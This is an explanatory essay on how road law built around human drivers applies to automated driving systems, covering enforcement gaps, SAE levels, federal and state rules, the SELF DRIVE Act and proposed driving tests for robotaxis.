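# Is "Can Computers Drive?" the Right Question? Human-Driver Standards and the Regulation of Automated Driving

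## What does the law expect of a human driver, and what is an automated driving system?

In automated driving, hardware and software drive a road vehicle while no person watches the road. Companies sell automated rides to the public in the United States and China and, on a smaller scale, in a few other countries. Road law developed around human drivers. Governments license them, police fine or arrest them when they break traffic rules, and courts make them pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Lawmakers and regulators now have to work out how much of that law can apply to machines.

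In September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody behind the wheel. The car was a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The officers wrote no ticket because, as the department explained online, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", but they did contact Waymo about the "glitch" (Newsday, 2025).

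The officers had much of the information they needed. A sign forbade the turn, they had watched the car make it, and they knew which company to call. If the car had been standing in a no-parking zone, they could have left a ticket on it, because a parking ticket goes with the vehicle. The blogger Mario Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, relayed San Francisco figures showing that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 a ticket.

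A moving violation was different. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol of the San Bruno police said that officers could ticket only a human driver or operator for one. The rule has a sensible purpose, as a writer pointed out in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*: the ticket reaches the person who broke the rule, and not an owner who may have been somewhere else at the time. In San Bruno it meant that officers had a plain breach and nobody who had committed it. Nor could they tell whose record the offence belonged on. Lawyers had seen this coming. The publications list of the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Publications*, includes a short article that Slate ran in December 2012 as *How Do You Ticket a Driverless Car?*

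California has since closed part of the gap. Its new rules, which follow from a state law called Assembly Bill 1777, took effect on 1 July 2026, as the Miami Herald (2026) reported in advance. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the procedure. An officer who sees an apparent violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer, either by leaving it with the car's registration papers or by handing it to someone the company sends. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit. Journalists called these notices traffic tickets, as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*,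 but the memo lists no fine, and the procedure looks more like incident reporting.

### Three controls on human driving

The first legal control on human drivers is licensing, which comes before the trip. Requirements vary by country, but an applicant usually has to reach a minimum age, see well enough, and pass both a test on the rules of the road and a driving test with an examiner. In Britain the driving test takes about 40 minutes. Someone who passes may then drive an ordinary car on any public road in the country, including at night, in snow or on mountain passes, even if the test covered none of these. The authorities can take the licence away later, for example after repeated offences or when a medical condition makes the holder unsafe.

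During the trip, drivers must follow traffic rules and pay attention. Some rules are precise, such as speed limits, red lights and limits on blood alcohol. Others leave a good deal to judgement. In Britain it is an offence to drive "without due care and attention", and courts judge the driving by the standard of a competent and careful driver. Other duties have little to do with steering. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper from the two bodies that recommend law reform in Britain, discusses obligations that would be awkward for a machine, including the driver's duties after an accident, obeying a police constable's directions, and making sure that children wear seat belts. Drivers who fail in their duties can face fines, points on the licence, disqualification and, for the worst driving, prison.

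After a crash, an injured person can sue the driver for negligence. The driver is liable if the court finds that they took less care than a reasonable person would have. An insurer usually pays, because Britain and nearly all US states require drivers to carry insurance. Negligence law compensates victims and also gives drivers some reason to be careful, if only to avoid higher premiums.

Each control makes up for weaknesses in the others. A forty-minute driving test is weak evidence of how someone will drive for the next fifty years, and licensing people on that basis would be reckless if police and courts did not deal with the unsafe drivers who pass. But the system also relies on assumptions so ordinary that statutes rarely state them.

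Each human-driven car has its own driver, so a police stop or a court's disqualification deals with only one bad driver. Cars that run the same software share their driving habits. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A correction to the software can also reach every car.

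The law also assumes that the driver has a human body and mind. Eyesight tests, alcohol limits and bans on hand-held phones address human weaknesses, and the operation in San Bruno targeted drunk driving. Software does not get drunk, but it may lack things that lawmakers never thought to require because every licence applicant already had them.

Examiners rely on this when they infer general competence from a small sample of driving. They watch an applicant turn, merge and park, and trust that a person who can do these things will cope with the rest. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo approached the stopped line, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated until officers closed the gap,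 then moved back into its lane. Driving tests don't cover moving police blockades, and they hardly need to for people, because a newly qualified 18-year-old who sees the patrol cars understands what the officers want.

Finally, lawmakers assume that drivers fear injury and punishment. A careless human driver may die in the crash, and one who survives may face prison. A company can't be physically injured, and it pays its fines out of revenue. Waymo's parking fines over those 18 months came to less than a million dollars. In October 2026, the company had just borrowed $5 billion, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). This comparison makes the human system look slightly better than it is, since many people also treat parking fines as a routine expense of city life. Companies do fear some things, above all losing permission to operate.

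### What counts as an automated driving system

Engineers and regulators take most of their shared vocabulary for driving automation from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Its basic concept is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of watching the road, deciding how to respond, steering, braking and accelerating. It does not include choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this entire task while engaged, with no human watching the road.

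Developers build such systems for particular conditions, which make up the operational design domain (ODD). The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission note that limits of geography, time or road type may define it. Suppose that a robotaxi's domain is the streets of one city in anything short of heavy fog. On a clear evening the system performs the dynamic driving task from pick-up to drop-off. If thick fog rolls in halfway, the car is leaving its domain, and something has to take over. That something is the fallback, which may be a person or the system itself. With no person on board to take the wheel, the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car endangers others as little as possible when it cannot continue the trip. Usually this means that it stops, preferably somewhere better than the middle lane. (Some United Nations texts say "mitigated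 risk condition".)

The SAE levels come down to who performs the dynamic driving task and who provides the fallback.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and remains the driver |
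| 3 | Conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | Performs the whole task within its ODD and provides its own fallback | Nothing; may be a passenger or absent |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the same as at Level 4, with no limit on the ODD | Nothing |

The levels record how a developer has divided the work between person and machine, though people often read them as a ranking of driving quality. A Level 2 feature could in principle steer more smoothly than a bad Level 4 system. The levels also don't mark a fixed sequence of development. The commissions describe two paths toward automation. On the "something everywhere" path, carmakers add more and more automation to the cars they sell to consumers. The "everything somewhere" path starts with high automation inside a small area and enlarges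 the area. Waymo has taken the second path, and its robotaxis are Level 4. Nobody operates a Level 5 vehicle.

The most important legal line is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the technology is a driver assistance system. It steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human must keep supervising and remains the driver. All three controls still apply to that person. If the car runs a red light, the police can ticket the human driver even if the system was steering. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system is driving while engaged and nobody has to watch the road, so controls aimed at a human driver start to fail. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3 for this reason.

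Terminology can easily blur the line between driver assistance and automated driving. Tesla has sold a driver assistance system under the name "Full Self-Driving", although its user must still pay attention to the road. In a 2025 article, Smith documented a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" properly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. The commissions' otherwise careful glossary mistakenly uses "automated driving system" in its entry for Level 2, where a human is still driving.

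### Where driverless vehicles run at the end of 2026

In 2018 the commissions remarked that neither had been asked before to recommend law for circumstances that mostly did not exist yet. Those circumstances now exist. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, recalled 4,488 vehicles in November, which is the best recent measure of its fleet. DiMauro reported that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

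In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa and put its total at 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas after the same launch, so the total depends on how the areas are defined. The company says it has driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously. Its busiest state is California, where it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The same article reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger, which means a Californian police officer who stops one of these cars will often find it empty.

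California's DMV barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, Kelety (2026) reported on 17 November in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. By that evening Waymo had paused freeway driving nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its service on ordinary streets continued.

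The best-known operator in China is Apollo Go, which belongs to the internet company Baidu. It gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as a year before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. At that time it operated in 22 cities worldwide, with new deployments in Switzerland and Abu Dhabi, and had stopped using safety drivers in every mainland Chinese city it served. In May 2025, Baidu put its driverless fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles. Apollo Go's domestic competitors include Pony.ai and WeRide, and in 2026 Smith and Sven Beiker published a guide to riding several companies' robotaxis in several Chinese cities. Two other American services also started in 2025. Tesla's, in Austin, began with an employee in the front passenger seat, and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox launched in Las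 Vegas.

### The capability question

With services on this scale, it seems natural to ask first whether computers can drive. The answer would seem to determine whether to allow deployment. The question is appealing partly because people are already licensed in roughly this way, by showing an examiner that they can drive. It also sounds like a question engineers could settle with tests and crash statistics, sparing legislators an argument about blame and acceptable risk.

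The question "Can computers drive?" fits the events of 2025 and 2026 badly. The San Bruno officers had just watched a computer drive, but they had no one to hold responsible. The DMV closed the freeways to Waymo but still let it carry passengers on city streets, a decision that neither a yes nor a no describes. Legal permission has also sometimes come before an answer. In a 2012 white paper, years before any company offered driverless rides to the public, Smith concluded that it was probably already legal in the United States for a computer to steer, brake and accelerate a car without real-time human supervision.

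## Can the law treat a computer as the driver?

Smith (2012) reached the conclusion in his title, *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, largely by elimination. In a summary for the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School, he started from the principle that everything is legal unless a law prohibits it. He then looked for a prohibition in an international treaty on road traffic, the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and the regulations of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency. He found much awkward wording but no clear ban.

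### The road traffic treaties

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 posed one of the stronger legal challenges to driverless cars. After the Second World War, thousands of Americans shipped their cars to Europe, where they met horses, livestock and unfamiliar road customs, as Smith recounted for Stanford CIS (2013). The convention set common rules for road traffic, and the United States ratified it in 1950. Article 8 says every vehicle "shall have a driver" and requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. It also requires a driver for draught, pack and saddle animals. No U.S. state can repeal a treaty, so a state that wanted driverless cars could not remove these requirements by passing its own law.

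Smith thought the convention probably did not prohibit automated driving, because a car is likely to satisfy Article 8 if a human can intervene. That reading fits a car with its owner in the front seat better than an empty robotaxi, since a remote assistant can usually advise the vehicle but not steer it.

Governments drew up a more detailed convention at Vienna in 1968. The United States never joined it, but it had 81 parties by 2020, according to *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (Smith, 2020). The drafters kept the driver requirement but made the text fairly easy to amend, since an amendment can take effect without each party's active acceptance. The parties have amended it twice to allow for automation. The first change, in force since 2016, permits systems that influence the driving if they meet UN vehicle rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The second, Article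 34 bis, has been in force since July 2022. It treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its legislation on how such vehicles operate.

Article 34 bis is a cautious legal fiction. It counts the requirement for a driver as satisfied without calling the computer a driver. Each country has to write both sets of rules for itself, and its decision to admit a system does not bind other countries. The Geneva Convention has no such article, so the United States still depends on an interpretation like Smith's.

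The state codes left more room for argument. Smith found that most of them assume a licensed human who can exercise judgement, and New York's told drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. Nevada tried to address this in 2012 with a regulation that treats whoever causes the system to engage as the operator, even if that person is not in the car. Smith (Stanford CIS, 2012) asked what counts as causing it to engage, whether the operator must be a natural person, and whether officials could lawfully name a human driver for a vehicle that by statute drives itself.

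Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* describes whether existing law allows automated driving as "a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion." A state that supports automated driving may well conclude that its laws already allow it, and a state that dislikes the idea will probably conclude the opposite. This gave little guidance to a company that wanted to operate in both.

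### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, asked NHTSA how federal standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave the controls out partly because it feared that passengers would try to overrule the software. The agency's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied on 4 February 2016. In a passage reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, he wrote that for a car no occupant can drive, the better reading of "driver" was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's car was the software.

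IEEE Spectrum's headline, *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver*, was typical of the coverage. The rest of the letter was less welcome to Google. The federal brake standard requires a pedal that the driver operates by foot. Hemmersbaugh could interpret "driver" to include software, but he could not ignore the foot requirement, and changing a regulation takes a formal rulemaking with public comment. Until then the brake pedal had to stay, as Tobe (2016) noted in *NHTSA redefines “driver” of self-driving car*.

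Proving compliance was another obstacle. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Hemmersbaugh held that NHTSA could accept such a certification only if the agency had some way to check it, and many of its tests assumed a person in the driver's seat. The letter from NHTSA (2016) attributes this to the age of the standards, which were written when drafters could reasonably expect every vehicle to have a wheel, two pedals and a human operator. Lincoln Daily News' *Google says U.S. guidance crucial to development of self-driving cars* reported that Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, called the reading of "driver" significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the standards. Google therefore still could not market its car, even though NHTSA had accepted that a computer could be a driver.

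### One machine, two regulators

In the same passage Hemmersbaugh described the software as "an item of motor vehicle equipment" that was actually driving the vehicle. American law had treated equipment and drivers separately for half a century. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 put vehicles and their equipment under federal authority, which NHTSA now exercises, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. This division caused little trouble as long as people did the driving. An automated driving system falls on both sides of it because it is equipment that also drives.

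Waymo's troubles in November 2026 show the effect. A person who drives off against a police hand signal commits a traffic offence, which the state handles. When Waymo's cars did this, the company issued a recall, the federal remedy for a defective product. California's DMV also barred the cars from freeways, much as it might restrict a person's licence.

The US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026 that kept the existing division between federal and state roles. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the department calls these roles "increasingly complementary", because a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. That is a fair point, but it also means that two governments can judge the same driving and disagree.

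### Rules that presume a human body

When a truck breaks down on a US highway, its driver has to get out and place warning triangles or similar devices on the road, some of them 100 feet away. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. Waymo, which then had a trucking programme, asked for an exemption in 2023, according to Overdrive's *DOT says it's full steam ahead on autonomous trucking rollout*. According to Covington (2026), a law firm's review of the year's rule changes, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused a request from the driverless-truck developer Aurora, and Aurora sued. Aurora dropped the suit in October 2025, and in January 2026 the agency granted a temporary waiver that other operators could use too. It later extended the waiver to 9 July 2026 and asked for comments on a five-year exemption. Aurora aims to have roughly 200 driverless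 trucks by the end of 2026, but in the first half of the year it relied on permission that lasted about three months at a time.

NHTSA has searched its own rules for similar problems. Its researchers examined 81 Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and published the results in four volumes, on which the agency invited new comments in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, the difficulties come from standards that refer to a driver and from test procedures that depend on a person's actions. The researchers wrote "technical translations", new wording meant to keep the same level of safety for a vehicle with no driver's seat. The 1966 Act already directs the agency to set performance requirements and leave the design to manufacturers, so a brake standard should in principle specify how quickly a car stops. The standard mentions a pedal because its drafters had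 no reason to imagine a car without one.

NHTSA began its revisions with crash protection. In 2022 it revised 13 standards and defined "manually operated driving controls", a definition that Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the linchpin of the later work. The agency's 2026 proposals would make exceptions for vehicles without such controls.

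| Standard | What it requires now | Proposed rule for vehicles without manual controls | Date of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | A display of the gear position that the driver can see | No display | 16 March 2026 |
| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting, wiping and washing | No requirement | 16 March 2026 |
| 110 | A tire-information label on the "driver's side" | Label on the left side or another approved place | 1 April 2026 |
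| 135 | A foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake | No pedal or hand control, but the same stopping distances | 26 June 2026 |

Work on other standards, including the one on mirrors and rear visibility, is also under way. In September, Fischer still described the whole group as proposed or in progress, and the department was still working on its rules in October, when Garner-Bunch (2026) covered the plans for trucks in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*. Removing the steering wheel requirement is further behind. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, said in July that the agency would "absolutely" consider it, but Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that he gave no timing. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that the federal standards have never required an accelerator pedal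 (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*).

Manufacturers who don't want to wait can apply for an exemption. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, needed one from parts of eight standards. An earlier exemption had let it run the vehicles but not charge for rides. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year commercially for two years. It was the first such exemption for purpose-built robotaxis. Applicants generally have to convince NHTSA that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies.

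Morrison argues that manual controls make no sense in a vehicle that no human will ever drive, and a stray foot on a brake pedal could interrupt the system at a bad moment. But someone may need to move the car after the system has failed. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, written for three senators after a hearing, Smith (2026) argues that firefighters and police should have access to some kind of manual control, with safeguards. He points out that talking to a remote assistant works poorly for a firefighter who is wearing bulky gloves and can't hear the car's speaker over the noise of the scene. That is a good reason to require some way for emergency crews to move a disabled vehicle, though it doesn't have to be a steering wheel and pedals in front of a passenger.

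### Rules that presume human judgement

Rewriting the vehicle standards is tedious, but the agency knows which words to change. Traffic law is harder to adapt because much of it works only if the driver understands the purpose of the rules.

In Britain, a driver on the side of the road nearest a solid white centre line may cross it, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The 10 mph limit is easy to program. But a broken-down van and a van queuing at a red light are both stationary. A program that passed both would drive into the oncoming lane beside a line of traffic, while one that never crossed the line could be stuck behind the broken-down van for hours. American state codes commonly have a similar exception for obstructions, under which the driver must decide when crossing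 is necessary and whether an oncoming car is too close.

Police gestures are even less precisely defined, and lawmakers never needed to list them. An officer directing traffic can wave a driver through a red light, and the driver has to recognise the officer, work out whom the wave is for and accept that it overrides the signal. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes. Fischer notes that the agency treated this as a shortcoming in the systems' capabilities rather than a rare edge case, although the letter set no performance standard. Federal highway officials are converting traffic rules into machine-readable form, which should help with speed limits and banned turns, but it is hard to see how a wave could be converted.

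Federal regulators have now started to consider how well automated systems drive. NHTSA's brake proposal did not address whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment, which the agency called "an independent question" about the automated system. An entry in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned regulations, describes a future rule on that question. NHTSA wants to identify the driving skills an automated system should have and test them in ways that are objective, practicable and repeatable. It is still preparing a first notice to ask for public views. In July it also began a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, responded that the project should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape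 Update*. If the federal government does examine how well a driver drives, it will be doing something Americans have always left to the states.

### The SELF DRIVE Act and preemption

Congress could change the boundary by law. Robert Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act as H.R. 7390 on 5 February 2026. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without first developing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. It would also stop NHTSA from requiring manual controls in a vehicle that only an automated system will drive, as long as passengers can make the vehicle enter a minimal risk condition and then get out.

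The disputed part of the bill is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. States and cities could not have a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. They also could not require manufacturers to report crash information that would go to a new federal database under the bill. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and environmental rules. A company that met the safety-case requirement could still be liable under common law, the basis of most injury suits.

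A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, but predicted that a bipartisan law would come eventually. In May, the House Transportation Committee approved a transport funding package that left out the bill but included a separate scheme for driverless trucks, under which federal regulators could override certain state rules. In its review that summer, the Eno Center thought a law on passenger vehicles was unlikely in the current Congress. Bills that have not passed will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

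Supporters want one set of rules for a product that crosses state lines. According to Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, Latta presents national standards as a way to fill gaps in the law. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July to avoid "a patchwork of State laws". Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo has lobbied for the bill against resistance from unions. The supporters' complaint has some merit. Washington, DC still doesn't let automated vehicles run without a human driver, and carmakers already have this uniformity for ordinary parts, because where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state generally can't impose a different one.

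Critics mainly argue that the federal government would provide little oversight in return for limiting the states' powers. In June NHTSA withdrew a proposal for a voluntary programme to oversee automated vehicles, after companies suggested that few would join and safety advocates objected that a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the breadth of federal authority in a draft of the bill. The draft's wording partly supports him. A state would lose its power to keep a vehicle off the market once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, a document that the company writes itself. NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked, and no official would have to read or approve it.

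Smith, who regards the companies as the drivers of their vehicles, doubts that preemption would bring the certainty its supporters want. He writes that the preemption provisions of the 1966 Act look simple, yet courts took decades to work out what they meant. The Supreme Court ruled out a suit over a missing airbag because the federal standard had let the carmaker choose an automatic seatbelt instead, but it later let a victim sue over a missing shoulder belt even though the standard had also offered a choice. He also notes that the patchwork of state laws has not kept Waymo out of California or Texas, whose approaches differ sharply, and that companies in China have to negotiate with each city before they can remove the safety driver.

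He lists a dozen questions that the new clause leaves open, and the events of November illustrate one of them. The bill never explicitly mentions the regulation of a vehicle's operation. If it had been law, Waymo could have argued that California's freeway ban prohibited its vehicles "in part", and the state could have replied that it was enforcing its traffic laws. A court would have had to decide between them, and the cars might have been back on the freeway in the meantime.

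Smith also asks whether a state could still require an automated driving system, or the company behind it, to hold the equivalent of a driving licence. Driver licensing is not on the bill's list of powers that stay with the states.

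## Would a driving test show that an automated system is fit to drive?

A state that wanted to license automated driving systems the way it licenses people would probably start with a road test. A short test is enough for people because the examiner can take their general understanding for granted. If no fire engine passes during the test, the examiner can still assume that the applicant would recognize one.

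An examiner who sees an automated driving system park neatly can't assume, as they might with a human driver, that it will also handle fire engines well. It may do so, but the evidence has to come from its encounters with fire engines or good simulations of them.

A driving test would also probably miss rare defects. Suppose a system fails at random on one in every 1,000 left turns across traffic. An examiner who watches 20 such turns has about a 98% chance (0.999^20) of seeing no failure, and would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A human applicant with an equally rare flaw would pass just as easily, but would then drive only one car. If 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recall, ran the defective software and each made ten such turns a day, the fleet would fail about 45 times a day.

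Real defects may also be less random than this. If a particular combination of light, road layout and traffic always triggers the mistake, a test without that combination will not reveal it, however many turns the examiner watches.

### Nevada's road test

Nevada officials gave Google's self-driving Toyota Prius a road test in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012. Chris Urmson sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong, and two examiners sat in the back, including Bruce Breslow, then head of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Harris's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* reconstructs the 22 km drive from the official log and emails.

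For each kind of situation, the examiners recorded whether the car drove itself, needed some help or handed over to Urmson. It did well in everyday traffic, merging onto a freeway, stopping for pedestrians and backing off when a cyclist weaved in front of it. At roadworks, it switched between autonomous and manual modes, then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. The car passed the test despite this and despite needing help with some turns.

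Google had mapped the area and chosen the route, and had told the state that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog. The test included no roundabouts. Breslow wrote to colleagues that they couldn't fail an applicant over traffic circles if the company said its vehicle couldn't yet handle them.

A human learner could not get roundabouts left out of a driving test, but a machine's test can reasonably omit them as long as its permission to drive does too. Nevada's test covered less than Google said its cars could do. The state had only the company's written assurances that the cars could handle rain and roundabouts. This mattered little in 2012, because the licence was for testing, and Google let it lapse a year later.

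### The Michigan driver's test

In October 2024 Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, called for a national driver's test that such vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. The tasks he had in mind included turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian (Krisher 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

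Liu's group has since built a two-part test. The group called the first part the "Driver Licensing Test" in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). It is now called the Behavioral Competency Test, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still compare it to a human licence test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The version they have tried out covers 14 skills, with 33 to 99 test cases for each. When another car cuts in, for example, the testers vary the gap and the difference in speed. They rate each case's difficulty by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with human braking in recorded cut-ins, and leave out trivial or impossible cases. They run each case three times. If the car collides in any run, it fails that skill and therefore the whole test.

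Testers can't try every gap and speed, so they have to infer how the system would handle the rest. Liu and colleagues assume that a system which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they use a narrower definition of "similar" for harder cases. When the passed cases and those similar to them cover enough of the possible cases, they certify the skill at a stated level of confidence. This inference is much more careful than an ordinary examiner's, but it still depends on the software behaving similarly in cases that look similar.

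The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, is meant to find failures that nobody thought to write a test case for. The system drives laps of a simulated town among virtual drivers who make human mistakes. Crashes are rare in realistic traffic, so the simulation makes the most threatening nearby driver misbehave far more often than a real one would, then gives the resulting crashes less weight. If it makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as it is on real roads, a crash caused by that manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an estimated crash rate for ordinary traffic.

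*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how Autoware Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, did on both parts. The system passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit nobody in 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it collided with the pedestrian in 79% of cases when they crossed elsewhere. People also find it harder to stop for someone outside a crosswalk, but an examiner who had seen a human applicant stop reliably at crosswalks would not expect such a large gap. After about 3,500 simulated laps, the system's estimated crash rate was roughly 3 per 1,000 miles, compared with about 3 per million miles for the average human driver.

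The researchers do not suggest that Autoware matches commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also gave it the exact positions of surrounding road users, so it never had to recognise anything through its own sensors.

The laps also revealed a bug in a small roundabout. When another car edged in at one particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Other cars merged without triggering the bug. The first part of the test could easily miss a defect this narrow, because it might occur only in conditions between two cases that the system passed. This is a good argument for including the second part. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

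Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, version 12.5.5, on two skills at a test track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases. They meant to show that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help. The result is weak evidence about the Tesla, because a system that failed one case in ten would still pass all ten 35% of the time. The software was also only a driver assistance system.

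Two years after Liu's appeal, there is no federal driving test. The US Department of Transportation helped fund the Michigan research, and NHTSA is still preparing its rule on driving skills.

### Screening out poor systems

Another proposal borrows from the eyesight check. In December 2024 Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, asked 2,130 adults about a required "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that 59% strongly supported the idea and another 20% somewhat supported it. The test would be more complicated than an eyesight check, which takes a few seconds because a person who can read a number plate at the required distance can also tell a child from a bollard. For a machine, testers would also have to check that it recognises what is in front of it and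 responds correctly. The test would at least cover the step that the Michigan researchers skipped in their simulations.

Tests like these are easiest to defend as a minimum screen. A system that hits most pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk should not be on public streets, and a few days on a test track would be enough to identify it. The test would be a small burden for good developers. Liu told Krisher that it should be "small cake" for a company confident enough to deploy on a large scale. In Liu's view, the alternative is a federal system that depends on companies to regulate themselves and reacts only after something has gone wrong.

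Liu and colleagues add that in one study, more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. That may partly reflect how much driving takes place in ordinary conditions, but it suggests that testing routine skills is worthwhile.

The main objection is that developers can train for a known test. Human learners do this too, and some practise the local test routes, but most of what they learn carries over to other roads. A developer could tune software to 14 published scenarios and improve it very little anywhere else. Keeping the test cases secret helps, and so does random traffic, which the Michigan researchers use in their simulated laps partly to make gaming harder, but neither removes the incentive to train for the test. The more a pass is worth, the more effort developers will put into passing, so a pass would be weaker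 evidence that a system is good than a failure would be that it is bad.

### After the test

For people, the road test is one part of a longer process. In many places new drivers start under restrictions, such as a ban on driving late at night. In Britain, drivers who get 12 penalty points within three years are usually disqualified. Licences must also be renewed, more often in old age.

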